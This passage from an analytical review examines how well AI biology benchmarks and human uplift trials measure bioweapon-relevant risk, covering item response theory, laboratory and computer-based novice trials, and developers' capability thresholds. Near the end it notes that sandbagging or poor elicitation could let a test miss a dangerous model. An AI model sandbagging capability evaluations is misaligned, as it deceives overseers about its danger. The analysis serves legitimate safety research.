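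An item three units too hard carries just as little information, because nearly every model fails it. Information also depends on discrimination. When the difficulty of two items matches a model's ability equally well, an item with a discrimination of 0.5 carries a ninth as much information as one with 1.5.

Some items are worse than uninformative. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measured discrimination more simply, by correlating models' results on one item with their totals on the rest. For two questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, the correlation was near zero or negative, so some models that did well overall did worse on them. A wrong answer key could cause this.

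The estimates can be unreliable because an AI benchmark may have thousands of items but fewer than 200 models, whereas tests for people often have thousands of test-takers. If every model passes an item, the data can't show how easy it is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their statistical model separately to two halves of their sample. The 25 most discriminating items on one benchmark kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%.

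Item response theory also assumes that, for a model of a given ability, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be a problem for AI benchmarks. For instance, five questions about the same failed experiment may provide little more information than one.

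The basic version also assumes a single ability. A VCT question with a photograph might be hard because of the virology or because the model reads images poorly, and a single difficulty value doesn't distinguish the two. Ai2, an AI research institute, has built a tool called BenchMIRT to separate the abilities mixed together in a benchmark.

### RAND's analysis of biology benchmarks

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to tests of dual-use biology to study what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. In their RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published in August, they found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a set of harder tasks still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

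The concentration is partly unavoidable, because a model that already passes the easy tasks can improve only on the hard ones, whatever their subject. It is more worrying that the hard tasks appear relevant to making a weapon, so the recent progress may not be confined to academic trivia.

But Ellison and colleagues describe the tasks' relevance to risk as theorized, and item response theory can't establish it. The method estimates a question's difficulty from which models pass and which fail. It would give the same difficulty to an obscure taxonomy question and a question about a step where attackers often fail if the same models passed both. To establish the link to risk, researchers would have to show that models with higher scores on these tasks help people more with real laboratory work.

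### The case for harder tests

With harder tests, researchers could again measure differences between leading models. Ho and Berg think such tests may be needed to reduce the uncertainty about risk. Sometimes changing a test's format makes it hard enough. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% in 2025, almost the same as the experts' average of 79%. More than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.4% on the version with written answers.

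More specialized questions can also help separate models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5 according to SecureBio, but it led the GPT-5.5 checkpoint by only about two points on the VCT.

The objection is that a question's difficulty for experts need not match the usefulness of its answer to an attacker. A beginner struggling with a routine technique doesn't need the rare knowledge that World Class Biology tests, and might get much more from a plain explanation of something every laboratory worker knows. Experts and models would both find a question about that easy, so it would be among the first that evaluators dropped as uninformative. Short knowledge questions also don't test the reasoning and planning needed to guide someone through a complex experiment, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and making the facts more obscure would not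 fix that.

Evaluators could also choose questions according to which steps of a task stop a novice, instead of relying on difficulty alone. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice with a model's help has a 95% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10% chance of completing the last. The chance of finishing the project is about 8%. A better model that raises the first four chances to 99% increases this to just under 10%, while another that raises only the last chance, to 50%, increases it to about 41%. The first of these better models might score higher on very hard questions about the first four steps, even though the second would be far more dangerous.

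Harder tests are also slow and expensive to write and check. Zhang and colleagues think even experts are becoming unable to judge models' performance reliably. When a model disagrees with the answer key on a question that most specialists miss, the key may be wrong.

Old tests may also still help compare new models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* took questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly, and gave AI judges only the newer models' correct solutions to them. The judges compared these solutions in pairs, and their comparisons predicted the newer models' ability on harder questions. The squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as able as the average earlier one.

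The experiment covered 16 models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, but included no biosecurity test. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, when a large jump in ability made a warning most useful. The error tripled or quadrupled in three of the four fields when the models' written reasoning was unavailable. This is a problem for outside evaluators because many developers don't reveal that reasoning.

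## Whether scores predict success in trials with people

To judge what a biology score means for real risk, evaluators need to know how much a model with that score improves what people can do. Models began to outscore most virologists on written questions in early 2025, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, according to a co-author of the largest uplift trial so far, writing for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems.

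### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, and a firewall blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results.

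Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous pathogen. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

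The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people who had access to models completed all three, compared with five who did not have access.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
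| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest is in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference by the trial's standard. But the researchers tested each task separately without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

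The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three developers belong, helped fund the trial and advised on parts of its design, but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance.

### What the trial could detect

The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and chose a sample large enough for 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of a significant result if the true difference was that large.

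A trial has less statistical power when success is rare. Hong and colleagues calculated afterward, using the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise completion to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

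If models nearly doubled the number of people who could finish, a trial like this would miss the effect almost two-thirds of the time. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting it would need roughly 440 people in each group.

The result still counts against a very large effect. If models had tripled the odds of finishing, about three-quarters of the finishers should have come from the model group. With nine finishers, four or fewer would come from that group only about 5% of the time. If models had doubled the odds, that would happen about 14% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against a doubling.

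To use more of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, in which the results on each task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that people with models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people would succeed without models, about 14% would succeed with them, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The estimated chance that models help at all is about 86%.

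The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Other versions of it gave broadly similar overall estimates.

People with models also tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry over. In separate analyses of four tasks, the estimated probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96%.

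Active Site's summary of its own trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant. This is a fair reading, and it is different from finding that models don't help. SecureBio regards the trial as the only uplift study so far with enough participants, but warns that people may take a null result to mean there is no risk when the study could not have detected it.

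Experts and practiced forecasters had expected a larger effect than the trial found. Their median predictions were 12% completion without models and 27% with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They may have expected a smaller effect on outbreaks because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

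### A larger gain at the computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much bigger effect in their study for Scale AI and SecureBio, also from February 2026. Its 57 participants were all novices in biology. Ten, mostly from fields such as English and sociology, answered questions from six benchmarks, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer coding task, with or without models.

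Novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. The odds ratio was 4.16, but Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat the phrase in their review. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%, which is about 3.6 times the original.

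An odds ratio exaggerates the relative gain in accuracy more when people do better to begin with. With the same ratio of 4.16, a starting accuracy of 50% would rise to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

Novices scored 5.1% on the VCT with only the internet and 27.7% with models. On the HPCT, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Novices with models beat the experts on both tests (experts averaged 31.0% on the HPCT), but they had up to 90 minutes for each question, at least three times as long as the experts. On the MBCT, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

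These comparisons rest on few answers. The study used 60 VCT questions and had two participants work on each, so the internet-only score of 5.1% probably represents about three correct answers. The participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for doing well, and those without models may have given up sooner on questions that looked hopeless.

A more basic limitation is that the study measured uplift on the benchmarks themselves. The questions were already written, so a novice could paste one into a model and copy the answer. When models score far above novices on a test, novices who can copy from them should score much higher than they would alone. The study is useful evidence that people without biology training can get good answers from a model, but it can't show that a benchmark predicts success at anything else.

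Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so many participants would have done better by copying the models' answers. Models scored 49.2% on the MBCT, compared with 25.3% for assisted novices, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people relied on the models too little. About 83% of participants with models tried to check the answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

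The assisted novices did beat the best model on HLE, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But HLE was one of the tests whose questions some participants had found online, and the study used only 18 of its questions, so this result is weak evidence that people and models do better together.

Models made no clear difference on a long exercise in virological design, where novices averaged 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from helping novices find the right information. The result is weak evidence, because only about 15 people took part and the researchers left out part of the instructions by mistake.

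### Why the same models helped so differently

Both studies gave people access to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences in the models' benchmark scores can't explain much of the difference in uplift between the studies.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time allowed | 156 hours in total | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
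| Who described the problem to the model | The participant | Usually the question writer |
| Success rate with models, compared with internet only | 1.4 times (0.7 to 2.6) | About 3.6 times (2.4 to 5.3) |

The last figure converts the odds ratio and its range, assuming 5% accuracy without models. The two ranges overlap slightly, so chance could account for part of the gap. Chan and colleagues suggest that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for work in a physical laboratory. The next generation of chatbots might help novices in the laboratory a great deal if chatbots' mistakes are what limits them now, but won't help much if the limit is hand skill.

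A lack of hands-on skill, the most familiar explanation, fits the results less well than one might expect. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and the researchers had expected novices to find it hard. Yet more than half of the novices working without models succeeded, and models seemed to help most on this task.

Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, which is closer to what written benchmarks test. The models often got these choices wrong. Participants who used the models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

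Hand skills still matter. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone perform a technique teaches novices things that a written explanation doesn't. Growing cells is only one part of the work, and we can't tell from the trial how many people failed the later tasks because of poor technique.

On ABC-Bench's task of designing DNA fragments, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 77.8% and those without scored 16.7%, which makes the models' trouble with assembling DNA more puzzling. The participants could program, and the task instructions specified exactly what they had to produce. In Active Site's laboratory, people had to work out what to ask and what information to give the model. This may explain some of the difference, but nobody has tested the same people in both situations.

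Hong and colleagues think novices may also be unable to recognize a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. Participants' opinions are consistent with this. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly thought models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the change probably doesn't just reflect how hard the tasks were.

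Novices in the computer-based study also had trouble judging answers. Those who used models averaged about 45% accuracy when they said they were 100% confident, compared with about 35% for equally confident novices in the internet-only group.

If this explanation is right, people with more biology experience should get more help from models. The trial found no sign of this in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. But everyone in the trial was a beginner, so the comparison is only weak evidence about trained biologists.

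Poor prompting could produce the same pattern. Participants had four hours of training with language models before the trial, and those with models later sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. The 40% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Anthropic's.

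Heavier model use did not clearly predict success, and Hong and colleagues conclude that more use doesn't simply lead to better results. For the task of growing cells, a typical difference in model use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (range 0.71 to 2.73). For image uploads, the ratio was 0.95 (range 0.59 to 1.52).

This is only weak evidence against the prompting explanation. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking. The number of prompts also doesn't show how good they were. A trial could test the explanation more directly by randomly giving some participants much better training in how to use models for laboratory work.

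More time might have turned the model group's lead at intermediate steps into more finished tasks. An attacker could work for more than eight weeks and more than four hours a day. But extra time would also help people without models. Half of the model group succeeded in growing cells within 31 days, compared with 45 days for the internet group. If the internet group would eventually catch up, models save time without greatly increasing the number of people who succeed.

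The trial also left out parts of a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anyone to use the product of one task in the next. A model might have helped more with finding equipment or planning the whole project, but the whole project would also offer more chances to fail, some of which no model could prevent. These differences make it hard to say whether the trial overstated or understated the uplift in a real attempt.

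A mixture of these explanations fits the results best. Models saved participants time on procedures the models could describe clearly, but many participants couldn't get accurate answers to more specific questions. The results cannot show how much better those participants would do with a newer model.

### Smaller trials and newer models

In most other trials, people wrote a plan and experts graded it. In a 2024 RAND study, 36 people with different levels of expertise planned a hypothetical biological attack. One model slightly lowered their scores and another slightly raised them, but neither difference was significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study measured the combined effect of the models' abilities and safeguards.

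In the same year, OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4 that had fewer safeguards with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. The model improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the groups is real, it would support the idea that people who know more biology can make better use of a model.

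Later trials found larger effects. In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefense experts graded the drafts. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. Anthropic attributes the difference from the earlier null result to better models. But Anthropic's participants, unlike RAND's, used a version without safeguards, so part of the improvement may have come from fewer refusals.

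Anthropic has since run similar trials with trained biologists. In one, PhD-level participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet on a virus reconstruction exercise done on paper. In the 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, which had 33 participants, those with a model scored 0.64 and those without scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. But the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

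Writing a plan is closer to the feared task than answering separate questions, because the participant has to connect the steps. But graders may be too generous to a well-organized plan, and one serious mistake is enough to make a plan fail. The average score could rise from 0.37 to 0.64 while the chance of success stays near zero, if the remaining mistakes are in essential steps. Nobody can safely carry out the plans to see whether the higher-scoring ones work better.

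Laboratory trials before Active Site's were much smaller. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants doing basic procedures. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without a model. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think, but acknowledged that the tasks were fairly easy.

A trial this small could hardly have found an effect. Suppose all four people with a model succeeded and only two of the four without one did. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model group's favor about one time in five.

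In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. The group with an AI reasoning model did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. Hong and colleagues list this pilot, the Anthropic pilot and the UK AI Security Institute's research on people doing laboratory work as examples of studies that were very small, short or both.

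Trials with 2026 models have so far tested written plans rather than laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a study in which the developer, Reflection, asked a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus with either its model Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reflection concealed which model each person was using and scored the plans on 14 things a workable one should contain. It describes the study as not statistically significant.

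Comparing two models can show what releasing one would add to the help already available, but not how much uplift either provides compared with the internet. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with a 2026 model, or experienced biologists with any model.

The evidence therefore comes from older models than the ones people now use. The best VCT score has risen by about 12 points since Active Site's trial began. That rise could mean that many more people would complete the laboratory tasks, or hardly any more, depending on how closely the score tracks uplift.

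### Using a few trials to calibrate benchmarks

SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", which are benchmark scores that rise and fall with uplift in real trials. Evaluators could then use those scores to estimate the uplift from a new model without running another trial. The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists use immune measurements that are easy to take to estimate how well a vaccine protects people.

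Testing whether benchmark scores predict success in trials with people would require detailed records of how participants used the models. For each problem, the records would need to show what the participant asked, whether the model's answer was right, what the participant did next and whether it worked. Researchers could then look for benchmark questions about the same problem. If one model repeatedly failed to help people avoid a common mistake and another succeeded, a useful benchmark should show the same difference.

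Active Site recorded participants' chats, searches and requests for materials, but participants could switch between models whenever they liked. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. So the researchers can't easily tell which company's models gave the most uplift, or compare each model's uplift with its benchmark score. A trial meant for calibration would work better if it assigned each participant a single model.

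A trial that measured only whether people finished the whole sequence would also have to be very large. Suppose 12% of people can finish with one model and 17% with another. A trial would need about 600 people using each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Trials of easier tasks would need far fewer people. Detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 75% would take about 120 people per model, although success at a single easy task is weaker evidence that someone could complete the whole project.

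A cheaper approach would be to reuse records from a finished trial. A comment on SecureBio's essay suggests checking how often participants failed because of a model's bad advice, then asking whether a newer model would have answered better and whether a better answer would have changed the outcome. Evaluators could give the newer model the novices' original questions. This would test it on questions as novices ask them, with details missing, instead of on questions written by experts.

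According to the comment, this requires many assumptions. A better first answer would lead to a different conversation, so the rest of the old record would no longer apply. A novice might also ignore good advice or carry it out badly. The method could provide stronger evidence about whether a newer model avoids a particular mistake than about how many more people would succeed.

Any calibration could also start to overestimate uplift, for example if developers began training models for the benchmark. It could also start to underestimate it. SecureBio points out that coding agents became widely useful soon after they passed a certain level of ability. If something similar happened in biology, a few more points on a benchmark could bring much more uplift than earlier trials suggested.

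SecureBio's essay describes this approach without reporting a calibration, and nobody appears to have published one. Active Site's trial gives one estimate of uplift for a group of models with similar scores, which isn't enough to show how uplift changes as scores rise. SecureBio says Active Site plans more trials. Repeating the same tasks with newer models would give a second estimate. Including a comparison group that uses the 2025 models, if they are still available, would help separate the effect of better models from the effect of users getting better at working with them.

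## What safety decisions the scores can support

Nobody has published a way to convert a biology score into an estimate of uplift, but developers still have to choose safeguards whenever they release a model. Several have policies that define levels of dangerous capability and call for stronger protections once a model reaches one. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that companies' levels were similar despite having different names. Anthropic has since renamed and redefined its levels.

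| Who the model could help | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training | CBRN-3 | CB-1 | High | CCL-1 |
| Well-resourced expert teams | CBRN-4 | CB-2 | Critical | Not compared |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and CB for chemical and biological weapons.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without proof of danger

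In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes filters for weapons-related biology and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy requires the higher level if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company can't yet show that the model is sufficiently far below it, so an inconclusive test is a reason to apply the safeguards.

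Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks about acquiring a virus, gave more worrying results when experts probed it, and used tools more effectively. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. But according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, Anthropic also reported that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and that it did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on some computational biology tasks.

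Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. It also withheld the grading rubric for its weapons-acquisition trial, in which people spent up to two days drafting a plan. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte did the grading.

Ho and Berg found the trial's danger threshold hard to interpret. Anthropic set it at a fivefold improvement over people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach it. Anthropic didn't say what range the scores could take.

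Anthropic has since said that Opus 4 was not capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. This doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary, because the CBRN-3 threshold concerns people with basic science training, whom a model may help even if it has little to offer an expert.

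### OpenAI's thresholds for individual tests

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High capability in biology since July 2025. When Ho and Berg wrote their review a month earlier, none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given clear danger thresholds for individual tests. OpenAI now publishes some, so outsiders can compare them with expert scores. For example, its VCT threshold of 31% is above the virologists' average.

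GPT-6 Astra passed the thresholds on the VCT and TroubleshootingBench but missed the one for ProtocolQA with written answers. OpenAI kept the High level despite the low score, which is sensible because a model that is weak at finding planted errors may still be useful to a novice. But the scores and thresholds alone don't show how OpenAI weighs conflicting results, or how many tests a model would have to fail before OpenAI removed the safeguards.

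The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's system card for that model thin compared with Anthropic's. He suggests that every company run all the tests that any of them runs. Ho and Berg noticed that people rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's private test, and his suggestion would address that problem.

### Claude Opus 5.5: above CB-1 and below CB-2

In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

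The company reached this conclusion largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the company's tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The summary of the system card says these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce experts, but doesn't name them.

A comparison like this repeats any mistake made in judging the older model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it also placed that model below CB-2, but said the judgment was much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

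Written tests can't settle the question at this level, because the models already do well on them. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 57.4% on the VCT and of 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks with a benchmark of 0.80. The more reassuring results came from trials with people. Participants who used the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures in a virology exercise, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate trial, graders found no plan that the model had greatly improved and that was also likely to succeed.

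Anthropic also changed its definition of CB-2 between the releases of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and printed both versions in the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. The old definition covered models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. In this version, the attackers are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19.

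Anthropic calls this a clarification and says its earlier conclusions would hold under either wording. The new definition is stricter about the help a model must give, because saving a team months of work isn't enough if the model can't replace the specialist the team lacks, but it is looser about the harm, because a less destructive weapon now counts. Whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach depends on whether a model is limited first by the help it can give or by the harm that help could cause.

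Critics had already accused Anthropic of moving its thresholds. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Setting a threshold in advance is less useful if the company can revise it as its models approach it.

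The level also doesn't fully determine the safeguards. Anthropic placed both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 below CB-2, but gave Opus 5.5 the stricter biology safeguards it had built for Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi had asked why Fable 5 needed stricter filters than Opus 5 when the two seemed similarly capable. He says Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required.

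### How much a low score rules out

In each case, the company had to decide whether its results were low enough to rule out a level of danger. That depends mainly on how often the test would miss a dangerous model.

Suppose evaluators start with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that 95% of safe models and 5% of dangerous models score low on their test. Out of 1,000 models, 200 would be dangerous, and 10 of those would score low. Of the 800 safe models, 760 would score low. A model that scores low therefore has a 10 in 770 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.3%.

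If poor elicitation or sandbagging makes the test miss 40% of dangerous models, 80 of the 200 would score low. Then 80 of the 840 low-scoring models, or 9.5%, would be dangerous. Evaluators would see the same score in both cases.

| Dangerous models the test misses | Danger after a low score, starting from 20% | Danger after a low score, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
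| 40% | 9.5% | 29.6% |

If, as before, a false all-clear is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, extra safeguards are warranted when the probability of dangerous capability is above about 5%. If that probability is 20% before testing, a low score would justify release without extra safeguards only if it came from the good test. If it is 50%, even a low score on the good test would be borderline. Evaluators have reason to start from a higher probability as models improve, so a test that was good enough for last year's model may not be good enough for this year's.

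Running several tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model scores low on two tests that each miss 40% of dangerous models. If the misses are unrelated, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 4%. If the same weak prompt spoils both tests, the probability stays at 9.5%, the same as after one low score. Ten reassuring results from a developer may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would.

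The main difficulty is that nobody knows how often the tests miss a dangerous model. To measure this directly, researchers would need a set of models already known to be dangerous. Experiments with models trained to sandbag give a partial answer but can't show whether a test covers the skill an attacker would need.

### The skeptics' case

Some researchers think developers and governments have given too much weight to biological risk from AI. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence for two threat models. In the first, a language model gives an attacker information and helps them plan. In the second, a specialized AI tool for biology helps design a more dangerous agent.

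For the first threat model, they found four studies in which people used language models to plan an attack. One had no comparison group limited to the internet, so it couldn't measure uplift. Two found no statistically significant uplift. The fourth, by Anthropic, reported minor uplift but didn't make clear whether it was statistically significant. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, took part in three of the four.

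Peppin and colleagues' deeper objection is that information is only an early step, because an attacker also has to get materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent. They knew of no experiment that linked better information from a language model to success at any of these later steps. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

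They make a similar argument about specialized tools. AlphaFold's predicted protein structures work less well than experimentally measured ones in some drug-design work, and someone still has to make and test whatever a tool suggests. They conclude that current models posed no immediate risk, but that dismissing future risk would be irresponsible. They recommend studying the whole chain from idea to attack, and concentrating on models built for biology instead of on all general-purpose ones.

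Part of this argument is out of date. The review covers models from 2024 and earlier, and later trials found clear gains on written plans and questions. Language models can now operate specialized biology software, so focusing on models built for biology would miss some of what a general-purpose model can do. Even at the time, "no significant uplift" was weak evidence of "no immediate risk", because small studies could easily have missed a real effect.

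The objection about later steps is stronger. Active Site's laboratory trial has since tested some of the physical work and found no significant increase in the number of people who completed the core tasks. Nobody has tested the whole process. If one of the later steps stops nearly everyone, a model could score very high on every benchmark and hardly change the risk.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than skeptics think. Its main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey also talked with three models from 2024 and report that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon.

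The bomb-maker shows that a determined person can master difficult technical work, but we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed, and chemistry is different from growing viruses. The conversations show that models can describe the steps. Active Site's trial tried to test whether novices could follow such descriptions, using newer models and easier tasks, and most participants did not finish.

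Brent and McKelvey also distrust current benchmarks, but for the opposite reason from the skeptics. They worry that inadequate tests and too much faith in tacit knowledge together create a false sense of security. They want tests that follow the structure of the whole task and measure whether a model can guide a user through each element of success. Peppin and colleagues similarly call for analysis of the whole chain, although the two groups disagree about what such tests would find.

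### Whether to wait for better evidence

SecureBio replies to critics of benchmarks by ranking the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, benchmarks and other tests of the model, large trials of people doing real laboratory work, and actual attacks or near misses. It compares benchmarks to the test-tube studies that drug developers run before clinical trials. These studies are less realistic than the trials but cheap enough to repeat often.

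Comparing benchmarks to test-tube drug studies is fair about cost but overstates the benchmarks' accuracy. Drug developers have decades of clinical results showing which test-tube findings tend to hold up in patients, while benchmark makers have only one large laboratory trial to check their scores against.

SecureBio's stronger point is that choosing to wait for trials also carries risk. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in between. A company that waited for the trial before choosing safeguards would have released at least one newer model without those safeguards, and the trial's results would still have been ambiguous. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat such trials perhaps once a year, not for each new model.

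Even real incidents may leave the risk uncertain. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company said the cases were evidence of what its models can do, but not that anyone would use that ability to make a weapon. It also couldn't say that the scientists had meant harm. Even after an actual attack, it could be hard to tell how much AI had contributed, since SecureBio expects the first AI-assisted attackers to be people who could almost have managed alone.

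Ho and Berg take a position between these two. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that models enable amateurs, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards. Both conclusions can be true because the results made the danger plausible and came nowhere near ruling it out, and a policy that requires ruling it out calls for safeguards in that situation.

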